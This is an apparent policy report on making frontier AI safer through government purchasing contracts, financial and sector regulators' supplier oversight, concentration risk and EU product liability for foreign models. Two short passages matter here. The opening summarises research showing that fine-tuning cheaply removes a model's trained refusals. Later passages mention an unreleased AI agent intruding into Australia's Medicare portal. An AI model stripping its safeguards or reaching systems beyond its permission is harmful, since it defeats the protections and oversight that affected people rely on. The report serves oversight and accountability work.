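A downloaded model keeps the refusals its developer trained into it, but anyone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing. In 2023, Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish did this to Meta's Llama 2-Chat for less than $200, using a single graphics processor. The largest version they modified, which had 70 billion weights, then refused only about 1% of harmful requests on two standard tests. Kimi K3 has 40 times as many weights, so the same work on it would cost more, but still a tiny fraction of the cost of training such a model.

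Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is harder to undo. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) found that models trained without texts on biological threats resisted extensive attempts to teach them the subject afterwards. The models could still use such information when a user included it in a question. The method also works less well for hacking, because a model that is good at writing software already knows much of what an attacker needs.

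Criminals can download the same models whatever a country's hospitals use, so a hospital that adopts one adds little to the danger of misuse.

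## What can governments require when they buy AI?

A ministry that buys AI can bind the supplier to conditions in the contract without new legislation. If the supplier breaks them, the ministry can withhold payment, end the contract or, in many countries, exclude the company from later tenders, all without help from a foreign court. If it has to pursue the supplier abroad, a buyer claiming damages is better placed than a regulator collecting a fine. More than 170 countries have joined the New York Convention of 1958, which obliges their courts to enforce most foreign arbitration awards.

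Public purchasing is about 13% of GDP in OECD countries, and public bodies in the EU spend around €2 trillion a year on it. Most of that pays for things like roads, medicines and weapons. If a country of 5 million people bought an AI assistant for 100,000 officials at $25 a month each, it would spend $30 million a year, which a large developer could do without. But developers have other reasons to want governments as customers. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their assistants to American federal agencies for $1, presumably to win users and reputation.

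### From the ministry to the developer

Many agencies have no contract with the developer of the AI they use. In a March 2026 specification, Yamagata Prefecture asked for a year's access to a generative AI service built on a major platform such as Microsoft's Azure OpenAI or Google's Vertex AI. The service must offer GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, or models at least as new. If the vendor supplies Claude through Vertex AI, the prefecture contracts with the vendor, the vendor with Google, and Google with Anthropic.

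A contract normally binds only those who signed it, so the prefecture cannot demand anything from Anthropic directly. The usual remedy is a flow-down clause, in which the vendor promises to put the same duty into its contract with Google and to have Google pass it on to Anthropic. But Google may refuse, especially if the vendor is a minor customer, and the vendor must then give up the sale or promise something it cannot deliver. If it makes the promise, the prefecture might win damages from it after an incident but still would not learn what had happened at Anthropic.

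Deadlines also add up along the chain. If each company has 72 hours to pass on news of an incident, Anthropic's warning can take nine days to reach the prefecture. To hear within three days, the prefecture needs a 24-hour limit at each step. A larger buyer could ask the developer for a short separate agreement on incidents and model changes, and leave everything else to the vendor.

### Japan's check sheets

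Japan's national government sets out its requirements for buying AI in check sheets. The Digital Agency's guideline on buying and using generative AI, *行政の進化と革新のための生成AIの調達・利活用に係るガイドライン* (2026), took effect on 1 September 2026. It applies to officials, who must pass its requirements on to suppliers through tenders, contracts and supervision. It does not cover systems that handle state secrets or sensitive security information, and it is only a reference for local governments such as Yamagata's.

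Each ministry's chief AI officer decides whether a planned use is high-risk, based on how much harm a mistake could do, who will use the system, and whether an official checks the output before using it. A tool that answers e-mails without a human check counts as high-risk, even if only one ministry uses it. The officer reports likely high-risk uses to an advisory board of experts, but the ministry makes the final decision.

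The purchasing check sheet has 33 requirements. *Reading DS-920, Japan's Government Guideline for Procuring Generative AI* (Hamamoto, 2026) counts 20 that apply in principle to every purchase, seven that apply only in certain cases, such as systems for the public, and six that earn a bidder extra points. Bidders must normally be able to name the exact version of the model, limit harmful output, and build the system so that the ministry can move to another vendor. Offering a choice of several models only earns extra points.

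For each requirement, the sheet suggests evidence that officials can ask for. A bidder might report how harmful its system's answers were in tests and how it measured harmfulness. For systems the public will use, officials can also ask about the AI rules in the developer's home country, in case those rules restrict what the model will discuss.

Before release, the ministry runs the system through its own test scenarios, and it can bring in outsiders to try to make it misbehave. After a major model update, officials recheck quality, bias, security and cost before giving users the new version. Yamagata's contract, however, requires the vendor to keep adding newer models during the year. An agency that wants every new model quickly has less time to test each one.

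If something goes seriously wrong, the chief AI officer tells the advisory board when it happens and again after the response. The Digital Agency advises ministries to consider contract terms that entitle them to the supplier's data and an audit. But the main text sets no deadline in hours or days, and its examples mostly concern bad output, such as a discriminatory answer or a faulty transcript. It also doesn't yet set detailed requirements for AI agents. If staff can build agents that act without a human check, the ministry must either restrict this or have staff report each agent before using it.

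The guideline could also add to concentration risk. It warns against relying on one family of models, but it encourages ministries to use shared AI systems on the government's cloud, which may put many ministries on the same model. The advisory board should at least be able to notice this, because ministries report their AI systems to it about once a quarter.

According to MLex's *Japan foresees widespread government GenAI use by 2027*, a Digital Agency survey found that about 90% of agencies were using generative AI by September 2025, with no reported risk incidents. That is mildly reassuring, but it leaves out any problems that went unnoticed or unreported.

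### The New South Wales questionnaire

The Australian state of New South Wales requires its agencies to assess every use of AI with its AI Assessment Framework, according to Digital NSW's *AI for public servants*. The agency answers 16 questions, and the answers automatically set the risk level and the steps it must take, as Apolitical's *New South Wales AI Assessment Framework* describes. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, helped design the framework to also account for how risks combine. A system that acts by itself, runs on outside servers and has little human oversight is more worrying than a system with just one of those features.

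A public chatbot that collects sensitive personal information is automatically high-risk. The agency must then carry out privacy, security, legal and accessibility reviews and submit the plan to an AI Review Committee. iTnews' *NSW gov to make AI risk assessments less "subjective"* quotes the state's Office for AI as saying that an assessment now takes less than 30 minutes instead of days.

Automatic scoring stops an agency from choosing a convenient risk level, but the agency can still influence the score by giving convenient answers. An official who expects staff to check every output will say that they do, even if the staff later stop checking. The framework binds the agency, not the supplier, so it affects a developer only when the agency needs the developer's help to finish a review. Digital NSW's *AI agent usage and deployment guidance* (2025) recommends a named owner, monitoring and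 audit logs for each agent. If the logs are on the supplier's servers, the contract has to give the agency access to them.

### Model clauses and a memorandum

A small buyer can reduce its legal costs by starting from model clauses. In March 2025, a group of public buyers supported by the European Commission issued a new version of the EU's model contractual clauses for AI, building on clauses the city of Amsterdam drafted in 2018. It includes a full set for high-risk systems and a lighter set for others. The full set turns the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight into contractual obligations for the supplier. The clauses are voluntary, and buyers attach them to an ordinary contract. They don't cover liability, payment or the choice of law, so a ministry still has to negotiate some of the hardest terms itself.

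Rwanda, a low-income country, approached the developer Anthropic directly and in February 2026 signed a three-year memorandum of understanding on using Claude in health, education and other public services. Such a memorandum usually records what both sides intend but gives neither a right to sue. It should at least give Rwandan officials a contact at Anthropic, which a reseller's customer may not have.

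Poorer countries may also get help from their lenders. The World Bank already requires suppliers on projects it finances to let it inspect their records, mainly to detect fraud. It could also use its standard documents to require suppliers to report AI incidents, so that each borrower would not have to negotiate for this separately.

### Seven clauses a ministry would want

The periods and amounts below are starting points for negotiation.

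| Subject | Clause in plain words | Evidence of compliance | Could a small buyer get it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Before we sign, you give us the developer's safety test results for this version and your own results on our tasks. | The reports, and our repeat of some of the tests | Published results, yes; unpublished ones, rarely |
| Model changes | You give us 60 days' notice before you change or withdraw the model, and keep the old version running until then. | Version numbers in our logs | Often, for withdrawals; less often for small changes |
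| Incidents | You tell us within 72 hours of learning of a serious incident that affects us, even if you don't yet know everything. | Dated notices, checked against the later full report | Usually from a vendor; harder from a developer |
| Audit | We or an independent auditor may inspect your records of our service once a year and after a serious incident. | The auditor's report | From a local vendor, yes; a developer will probably offer a certificate |
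| Security | You protect our data, do not train models on it, and keep access logs for a year. | Certificates, outside security tests and the logs | Yes, on most business plans |
| Continued service and exit | If access stops for any reason, you move us to an agreed second model within five days and return our data in a usable form. | A yearly rehearsal | Yes, from a vendor that offers several models |
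| Liability | You pay for losses that your breach causes, up to five times the yearly fee. | Proof of insurance or of local assets | A lower limit is more likely |

The incident clause should cover every model the developer runs, including unreleased ones. If an Australian agency had signed a contract with OpenAI that included this clause, the government would have learned of the Medicare intrusion by 15 August 2026 and could have closed the portal almost four weeks earlier.

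Some developers already give notice before they withdraw a model. Anthropic has promised at least 60 days' notice for its public models in its published policy. A ministry would still have to ask about smaller changes, such as a new filter, which can block work the tool did the day before.

A certificate may cover less than the buyer thinks. Japanese ministries normally have to choose cloud services for confidential information from a government list of services that have passed a security assessment. But when a cloud company registers its AI platform for the list, the Digital Agency does not require it to register each model on the platform. A ministry can therefore use the listing to judge how well the platform protects data, but not how a particular model behaves.

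The continuity clause cannot override a government order like the one on Fable 5. It pays for a tested replacement model, so it is of little use if that model comes from the same developer.

Liability is hard to negotiate because a vendor does not control how the developer trains the model. The Digital Agency accepts that a vendor often cannot guarantee a level of accuracy, and suggests that ministries instead ask for technical help to improve the results. Compensation works better for things the vendor controls, such as a late warning, a data leak or an unannounced change.

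### What trade agreements allow

A ministry can usually require evidence from every bidder, but trade agreements often stop it from favouring domestic companies. The main one is the WTO's Agreement on Government Procurement, whose parties include the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom, South Korea and Australia. For the contracts it covers, a government must treat suppliers from other parties no less favourably than its own. The agreement has exceptions, including one for national security. Brazil, India, Kenya and Nigeria have not joined, so they have more freedom to favour local suppliers unless another agreement prevents it.

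In an April 2026 tender notice for help with auditing its systems, Japan's Digital Agency listed the WTO agreement and the country's trade deals with the EU and the United Kingdom as applicable. It still planned to award the contract without open competition, under an exception that protects exclusive rights. A ministry that depends on one company's proprietary software could end up using the same exception.

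Japan's guideline contains both kinds of rule. It requires evidence in the form of test results and incident procedures. The credit that officials give to digital start-ups is a preference, meant partly to build up the domestic AI industry, and does not make a system safer. Bidders can also earn extra points if their system suits the Japanese language and culture. Foreign developers can earn these points too, but Japanese developers will probably find it easier.

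Brookings proposes that middle powers buy together and require legal control over the supplier for critical systems. That requirement makes sense if governments fear another American shutdown, but it could exclude companies because of where they are based. Governments could more easily defend a requirement that the service keep running when any one government orders a supplier to stop, since an American company could meet it by providing a backup model from elsewhere.

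Several trade agreements also forbid governments from demanding a foreign company's source code as a condition of selling its software. One is the CPTPP, whose members include Japan, Australia and Singapore. However, its digital trade chapter does not apply to government purchasing, and the rule makes an exception for commercially negotiated contracts. A ministry may therefore ask for source code, though the developer of a closed model will almost certainly refuse. It is less clear whether a model's weights count as source code. None of the seven clauses requires the developer to hand over source code or weights.

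### Standard terms that small buyers cannot change

Large suppliers sell on standard terms, and a ministry with a few thousand users has little hope of changing them. Governments may do better by negotiating for many users at once, as the Netherlands did. In 2018, a privacy review for the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security found serious problems with the data that Microsoft Office collected about its users. The ministry negotiated new privacy terms for about 300,000 government workstations, and in November 2019 Microsoft announced that it would offer them to commercial customers worldwide.

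Purchasing by the Netherlands, an adopter country, changed an American supplier's terms far beyond Dutch borders. But the case concerned office software, and the ministry could rely on European data protection law. It is good evidence that a well-organised buyer can change how a supplier handles data, but much weaker evidence that it can change how a developer trains or tests a model. Japan's current rules are only three months old, so it is too early to judge their effect on suppliers.

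Even a very large buyer can fail to get the terms it wants, and buyers do not always want more safety. In February 2026 the US Defense Department demanded that Anthropic drop its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products.

A government that cannot change a supplier's terms can still limit how it uses the product. Japanese officials who use a service on standard terms alone must in principle keep confidential information out of it. This restriction makes the service somewhat less convenient, but it does not need the supplier's agreement. If officials need stronger promises from the supplier, the Digital Agency tells them to consider buying under an individual contract.

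### Promises on paper

A supplier can satisfy many purchasing rules by writing good documents. To meet the first of Japan's 33 requirements, a company need only be able to declare that it understands and follows the national guidelines for AI businesses. Much of the suggested evidence for the others consists of descriptions of methods and policies, which could be nearly identical for a careful company and a careless one.

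The best remedy is for a ministry to run its own tests. A health ministry could keep 200 difficult patient letters that no supplier has seen, have each new version of the model summarise them, and compare the results with summaries its doctors wrote. This takes staff time but no special access to the model, and it would catch a summary that leaves out an allergy. The ministry would still depend on specialised testers to check for dangerous capabilities such as hacking.

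### Private companies and models the state never buys

Purchasing rules can affect how private companies use AI when they work for the state. A regional office of Japan's Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism uses a checklist, *生成AI利活用計画書 発注者確認チェックリスト*, to review its contractors' plans for using generative AI. Officials check that the contractor has named the service and its provider, described the data it will enter, and covered each subcontractor's use. An engineering firm that prepares such a plan for a public project may well follow it on private ones, but it doesn't have to. Purchasing rules also don't affect a bank that has no government contracts.

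An open-weight model may come with no supplier. If a ministry downloads Kimi K3 and runs it on its own machines, the developer, Moonshot, has promised the ministry nothing beyond the licence. The ministry can hire an integrator to test, monitor and update the system, and can put most of the seven clauses in that contract. But the integrator cannot report an incident that only Moonshot knows about.

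If a developer signs an incident clause when it sells a government one product, the clause can also cover models the government never buys. A developer that has no contract with the government, either directly or through a reseller, has no contractual duty to warn it about incidents.

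## What can sector regulators require of the firms that use AI?

A bank regulator can act on frontier AI without waiting for an AI law, because it already licenses banks, receives their reports, inspects them and can fine them. These powers cover every bank, whereas purchasing rules cover only firms that work for the government. Schwab and colleagues add that firms already know how to report to their regulator and that the law already recognises many of the harms.

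Energy and health regulators are in a similar position. The EU's NIS2 Directive, a cybersecurity law from 2022, requires power companies and hospitals to manage the risks that come from their suppliers. This duty covers a grid operator that relies on Claude, although the directive does not mention frontier models. Each EU country must set the maximum fine for the most important of these organisations to at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover. Financial regulators have done the most about shared suppliers, so most of the evidence comes from banks.

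### Ten banks and one supplier

Concentration risk is the danger that many organisations fail together because they depend on the same supplier. Suppose ten banks each use an AI supplier with a 2% chance of failing in any month. The expected number of banks that lose their supplier is 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 a month, whether they share one supplier or use ten independent ones. But the chance that all ten lose their supplier in the same month is 2% if they share one and almost zero if they use independent ones.

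| In a given month | One shared supplier | Ten independent suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of banks affected | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Chance that at least one is affected | 2% | 18% |
| Chance that at least three are affected | 2% | 0.09% |
| Chance that all ten are affected | 2% | About 1 in 100 million billion |

When all ten banks share one supplier, they fail together about once every four years, whereas with ten suppliers some bank is in trouble far more often but the other nine can carry on. Each bank faces the same 2% risk either way, so only someone who can see all ten will notice the difference.

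The low figure for ten suppliers holds only if the suppliers fail independently. If a quarter of each supplier's failures come from a cloud service that all ten use, each bank's risk is still about 2% a month, but the chance that all ten suppliers fail together rises to 0.5% a month, or about once in 17 years.

### Different brands with the same weakness

Suppliers that look independent often aren't. Take three banks that have bought AI from three different companies.

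| Bank | Product | Model | Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fraud checker from a British vendor | Claude | Amazon |
| B | Customer-service tool from an Indian vendor | Claude | Google |
| C | Assistant bought from Google | Gemini | Google |

If Anthropic withdraws the model, A and B lose their tools. An outage at Google's cloud stops the tools at B and C. A US government order covering both developers could stop the tools at all three.

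Different models can also make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim, Avi Garg, Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg compared the answers of several hundred models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Two banks using different models might therefore miss the same kind of fraud.

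The best recent figures on how much financial firms depend on outside AI come from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that mattered most to the firms, up from 35% in 2024, according to *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026). Only 24% of firms said they knew their suppliers' systems deeply, compared with 77% for systems they had built themselves. Most firms (81%) relied on the supplier's assurances and the contract.

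Three suppliers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported in a survey, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). Only about 100 firms completed the whole survey, and their answers were self-reported. The 79% is a share of relationships, so it does not show how many banks would stop working if one of the three suppliers failed.

In November 2024, the Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from the largest economies, named dependence on a few AI suppliers as a risk to financial stability. It found in October 2025 that authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI in finance, partly because they lacked comparable data.

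Failures at ordinary technology suppliers are already common. *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026) attributes a third of technology failures at EU financial firms to outside suppliers. *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (EconoTimes, 2026) puts the suppliers' share of cyber incidents affecting euro area banks at about one in five. *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* (Morrison Foerster) describes a cloud outage in October 2025 that hit many financial firms at once.

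### A register of AI suppliers

To find shared suppliers, a regulator needs a list of suppliers from every firm. Article 28 of the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires each financial firm to keep a register of its contracts for technology services and give it to its supervisor. DORA defines those services broadly enough to include an AI model that a bank uses over the internet. From 2027, firms in Britain will have to tell regulators more about their suppliers, according to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* (2026).

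For AI, the register should record not only the vendor's name but also the model and its version, the cloud it runs on, the work it does and what the bank would use instead. The regulator can then add up the entries and find, for example, that seven of the ten largest banks check payments with the same model.

A register goes out of date quickly. A vendor may change the model inside its product, or add an AI feature to software the bank bought years ago, without a new contract. The regulator can partly solve this by requiring banks to use only vendors that promise to report such changes.

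### Limits on dependence

DORA requires firms to assess their dependence on suppliers but doesn't limit it. Before a firm signs a contract for a critical function, Article 29 requires it to consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether the firm already relies on the same supplier elsewhere. The firm must also weigh the costs and benefits of alternatives.

International banking standards generally cap a bank's exposure to any one borrower at 25% of its core capital. A regulator could similarly bar each bank from running more than half of its critical functions on one AI model. But if a country's ten banks all split their critical functions evenly between Claude and Gemini, they would all comply with the rule and still lose half of those functions at the same time if either model failed.

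A sector-wide limit would address that, but the regulator would have to decide which banks must give up the model they prefer. Using more suppliers also costs money, and each added connection gives attackers another way in. Requiring banks to be able to switch models is probably better for most countries than telling them which one to use. A country with three large banks may still want to ask one of them to use a different model.

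### Practising without the model

The regulator can ask a bank to show that it can switch suppliers. DORA requires firms to have exit plans for suppliers that support critical functions and to test their continuity plans at least once a year. British rules require a bank to set the maximum tolerable disruption to each important service, and to stay within that limit in severe but plausible scenarios.

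Suppose a bank uses a model to clear 6,000 suspicious-looking payments a day and has decided it can tolerate a backlog of 10,000. It switches the model off for a test. Thirty employees each check 80 payments a day, or 2,400 in total, so the backlog grows by 3,600 a day and passes the limit on the third day. The bank now knows it needs more trained staff, or a second model that it can start using within two days.

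A regulator should also read the banks' plans together. If all ten plan to switch to the same second model, its developer may not have enough computing power to serve them all at once. No bank can discover this by testing its plan separately from the others. The American order against Fable 5 would make a good scenario for a joint test.

### Human control of critical actions

A regulator can require a person to approve actions that are hard to undo, such as releasing a large payment, changing a patient's dose or disconnecting part of a power grid. To make this work, the firm has to:

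- list the critical actions and name who may approve them;
- withhold from the model the passwords and permissions it would need to act alone;
- record what the model proposed and what the person decided;
- keep a way to stop the model at once.

Some of this is already law for other kinds of software. EU rules require firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders immediately.

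Such a rule would not cost banks much at present. In the Bank of England survey, 80% of firms used AI agents but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy, and fewer than 10% expected agents to execute trades within a year. The rule will be harder to introduce once firms have dismissed the staff who used to make these decisions.

The main objection to requiring human approval is that people stop paying attention. An employee who approves 500 payments a day and finds one error a month may soon approve everything without checking. The regulator can require the bank to add payments with deliberate errors to the queue and report how many the staff catch. If they catch few, the bank has to slow the work down or limit what the model may propose.

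Human approval also doesn't help much when the danger comes from many firms' systems acting together. 凤凰网 describes a Wharton School simulation in which trading programs, without communicating, gradually learned to respond to one another in ways that manipulated prices. Each trade could seem reasonable to the person approving it, so a regulator would have to look at the whole market.

### Overseeing the supplier directly

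All of these tools place duties on the bank. The EU and Britain have also given financial regulators some power over the suppliers themselves.

Under DORA, the three European supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and markets can designate a technology supplier as critical. They consider how badly its failure would disrupt finance, how important the firms that rely on it are, whether those firms use it for critical functions and how easily they could replace it. In November 2025 they designated 19 suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft.

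OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reported that officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December thought specialist AI developers were likely to meet the criteria in future. Marc Andries, who helps lead DORA's oversight, indicated that AI companies had expressed interest in joining, but there was no timetable. The developers presumably expect supervision to reassure their banking customers.

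A designated supplier must answer questions and accept investigations. If it refuses, the overseer can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover per day for up to six months. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is about €550,000 a day, or roughly €100 million over six months. The overseer can only recommend changes to the service, and the supplier may decline if it explains why. National supervisors can then, as a last resort, order banks to suspend or end their use of the service.

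That last power matters most for a foreign supplier, because the supervisor gives the order to banks it licenses. DORA also forbids financial firms to use a critical supplier from outside the EU unless the supplier sets up an EU subsidiary within a year of being designated critical. An inspection in California, however, requires the supplier's consent and can go ahead only if the American authorities do not object. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that risk managers question how much control the regime provides over American cloud companies.

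Britain has a similar regime for what it calls critical third parties. The Treasury designates the suppliers, while the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA set rules for them and investigate (HM Treasury, 2024). The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* names the first four as the cloud businesses of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle, designated from 13 July 2026. They must test how they would cope with disruption and report incidents in stages to regulators and affected firms, according to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*.

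The Treasury designated BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 as critical third parties on 17 November, as Wraight (2026) reported in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*. The list now has nine firms and still doesn't include OpenAI or Anthropic. In January, Parliament's Treasury Committee had called for the major AI and cloud providers to be designated by the end of 2026 and accused the authorities of a "wait and see" approach to AI. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, rejected that description in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026).

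Google, a frontier developer that builds Gemini, has already been designated under both regimes. But the British designation covers only the systemic services that Google's cloud business provides to finance, and the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) limits oversight to the resilience of those services. Regulators can ask how quickly Google would restore a failed service, but they have no general power under this regime to judge whether Gemini is safe.

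Regulators might wait to designate AI developers because a bank can probably manage for a week without a chatbot, and the British test is whether a supplier's failure could threaten financial stability or confidence. The argument for acting now is that regulators need to understand the developers before the banks depend on them. In the Bank of England survey, 40% of firms already rated their dependence on critical suppliers as a high or severe concern, and 63% expected to do so within three years. Regulators could start by asking developers to share information voluntarily, then designate them when the registers show that enough critical work depends on them.

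Britain may extend powers of this kind beyond finance. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the government proposed a clause in its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. The bill also updates the country's cybersecurity rules for energy, health, transport and water.

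### Guidance in the UAE, South Korea and Australia

Other regulators have relied more on advice. The UAE Central Bank's 2026 guidance deals with prevention, such as yearly outside reviews of AI suppliers' cybersecurity. Schwab and colleagues found 32 provisions on general-purpose AI in the UAE, but none on reporting serious incidents.

South Korea's 2026 AI guidelines for the financial sector ask companies to tell their supervisor immediately if an AI incident that could grow into a systemic risk has happened or may happen. Companies can therefore report a danger before anything has failed, through a channel they already use. However, the guidelines are voluntary, set no deadline in hours and have no penalty for failing to report.

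The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies and financial markets, urged firms in a 2026 open letter to get the basics of cybersecurity right as frontier AI spreads. Nayyar (2026), in *‘It is a Riddle, Wrapped in a Mystery, inside an Enigma’*, calls the advice measured but insufficient, because good passwords and timely software updates would not have kept Fable 5 running in June. Nayyar wants company directors to treat the choice of an AI supplier as a geopolitical decision, and warns that replacing American models with Chinese ones may only exchange one dependence for another.

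Australia's prudential regulator, APRA, wrote in a June letter on geopolitical risk that reliance on critical suppliers, often overseas, makes such risks harder to manage. Its binding standard CPS 230, in force since July 2025, requires banks, insurers and pension funds to send it a yearly register of their important suppliers and to test their own continuity plans. APRA can apply both requirements to AI without new legislation.

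### A failure without an outage

Financial regulators wrote most of their incident rules for systems that stop working or leak data. DORA defines an incident as an unplanned event that compromises the security of a firm's network and information systems and harms its data or services, so a model's failure can be serious without counting as an incident.

Suppose a developer updates a model that ten banks use to detect money laundering, and the new version clears a type of transfer that the old one flagged. The service stays up, no data leaks, and the banks don't report the transfers as suspicious because the model no longer flags them. Schwab and colleagues warn that such a failure may not trigger any duty, however serious it is.

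Regulators can keep existing reporting channels and change which events firms must report. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, for example, has told firms to file a report when they suspect that someone has used generative AI or a deepfake. EU medical device law requires manufacturers to report a malfunction that might have led to a patient's death or serious harm, even if the software never went down. That law covers diagnostic tools, but usually not general assistants that summarise letters.

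A regulator could require banks to report when a model's performance falls. Each bank would keep 1,000 past cases of money laundering and run the model on them after every update. If the model caught 960 before an update and only 890 after it, the bank would report the drop. One report may mean that the bank set something up badly. If ten banks report drops in the same week, the regulator can be fairly sure that the fault is in the model, and can warn banks that have not yet installed the update. The test would still miss a drop in performance on any kind of laundering that is not among the 1,000 cases.

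## Who pays when a foreign model causes harm?

Suppose a private clinic in the EU uses an American model to set doses of a blood thinner. After the developer updates the model, it sets some doses too high, and 500 patients suffer serious bleeding. Their losses average €200,000 each and total €100 million. The clinic has assets of €5 million. It bought access directly from the developer, under a contract that caps damages at €200,000.

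The clinic can pay only about 5% of its patients' losses. To get the rest, the patients need a law that makes the developer liable and a court that will hear the claim. They then have to prove their case and collect the money, possibly in California.

### Suing the clinic or the developer

The simplest claim is against the clinic for negligence, which means a failure to take reasonable care. The patients have to prove that the clinic was careless and that this caused their injuries. It might have been careless, for example, because nobody checked unusual doses. If the clinic tested the model and had nurses check its work, it may have taken reasonable care, in which case the patients would get nothing from the clinic.

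The patients can also sue the developer for negligence. That is harder to prove, because they would have to show what tests a careful developer would have run on the update, and the records are in California.

Under strict liability, a defendant has to pay even if it was careful. Product liability is usually strict, so the maker of a defective product pays for the harm the defect causes. The victim has to prove the defect but not carelessness. In many countries, however, it is unclear whether a model on a foreign server is a product at all.

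Courts in the patients' country can hear the claim against the clinic, and courts in most countries will also hear a claim against a foreign company over a local injury. The clinic's contract may require disputes to go to a court in California, but the patients did not sign it. Under the Rome II Regulation, EU courts usually apply the law of the country where the victim lives, if the product is on sale there.

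The patients could instead sue in California, where the developer has its money. But an American court may decline the case if it thinks another country's courts are better placed to hear it. After the gas leak at Bhopal in 1984, the Indian government sued the American company Union Carbide in the United States. A New York court sent the case to India in 1986, and three years later India settled a claim of more than $3 billion for $470 million.

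### The EU's new product liability directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes the claim against the developer much easier. It defines software as a product, even when customers use it only over the internet, and treats AI developers as manufacturers. A contract cannot limit what an injured person may claim, so the €200,000 cap does not bind the patients.

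The directive replaces one from 1985 and applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* notes that this date corrects a one-day error in the original text. EU countries must write the directive into national law by the same date. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) lists Germany, Finland and Czechia among the countries that had published draft laws as of June. If a country misses the deadline, patients there cannot rely on the directive itself in a claim against a private company.

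A model already on sale, such as Claude Fable 5, stays under the old rules unless the developer modifies it substantially. An update can count as a substantial modification if it makes the model more dangerous and changes its performance in a way the developer's risk assessment did not foresee. The clinic's faulty update could well qualify.

The patients would prove their case in stages:

1. They present enough facts to make the claim plausible, such as the dosing records from before and after the update.
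2. The court orders the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and can require a clear explanation of technical material. It can also protect trade secrets.
3. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the model was defective.
4. If the developer complies but the case is still too complex to prove in the usual way, the patients need only show that a defect is likely. They do not have to explain how the model works inside.

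The third step is particularly useful against a foreign company, because a court in Lisbon can rule against a developer that withholds its records even though it cannot search the developer's office in San Francisco.

The developer can contest each presumption. It cannot avoid liability by showing that the model was safe when first released, because it controls the updates. But it is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence could be important for frontier models, whose developers often cannot predict how they will behave. An EU country may abolish the defence for particular types of product if it can justify this in the public interest.

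A developer might also argue that its model only supplied information, which the directive does not treat as a product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled under the old directive that inaccurate health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. The paper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. If the clinic's model controls the pump that delivers the drug, the patients can answer that the software itself injured them. If it only advises a nurse, the developer's argument is stronger, though no court has yet settled the point for AI.

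The directive also leaves out much of the harm that makes AI a systemic risk. It covers death, injury, and damage to people's property or private data. Companies cannot claim under it, and nobody can claim for purely financial loss. If a faulty model blocked a country's payments for a week, shops that lost sales would have to rely on their contracts or on national negligence law, which often does not cover such losses either. The directive does not cover unreleased models, so it would not help anyone injured by an agent like the one that entered Australia's Medicare portal.

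### Does a model reached online have an importer?

When a manufacturer is outside the EU, the directive lets victims bring claims against other parties inside it. One is the importer, defined as whoever places a product from a third country on the EU market. The importer of a toaster is the company that first brings it in and sells it. It is less clear who, if anyone, imports a model that runs on a server in Oregon, because only questions and answers cross the border.

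The directive defines "placing on the market" as the first supply of a product for distribution, consumption or use in the EU. If the American parent company sells access directly to Europeans, it makes that first supply itself. It would then be its own importer, so the patients would have no one else to sue.

European customers of OpenAI and Anthropic generally contract with the companies' Irish subsidiaries. A subsidiary that makes the first supply in the EU seems to fit the definition of an importer, even though it never handles goods. Courts have yet to test this reading.

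The authorised representative is a more certain defendant. The directive makes a non-EU manufacturer's representative liable alongside the manufacturer, and the representative that the AI Act requires appears to qualify. A small representative may therefore owe the patients €100 million, which it cannot pay. A sensible representative will accept the job only from a developer it trusts, and will make that developer promise to cover such claims.

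If a victim cannot identify any responsible company in the EU, they can ask a local reseller to name one. The reseller becomes liable if it fails to name such a company, or its own supplier, within a month.

Under the directive, a company that builds a foreign model into its own product counts as a manufacturer and is also liable for defects in the model. This matters most for open-weight models. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, and Moonshot might claim this exemption for Kimi K3, although it also sells access to its models. Even if the exemption applied, patients could still sue a European company that built a medical product on the downloaded weights.

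### The AI Liability Directive

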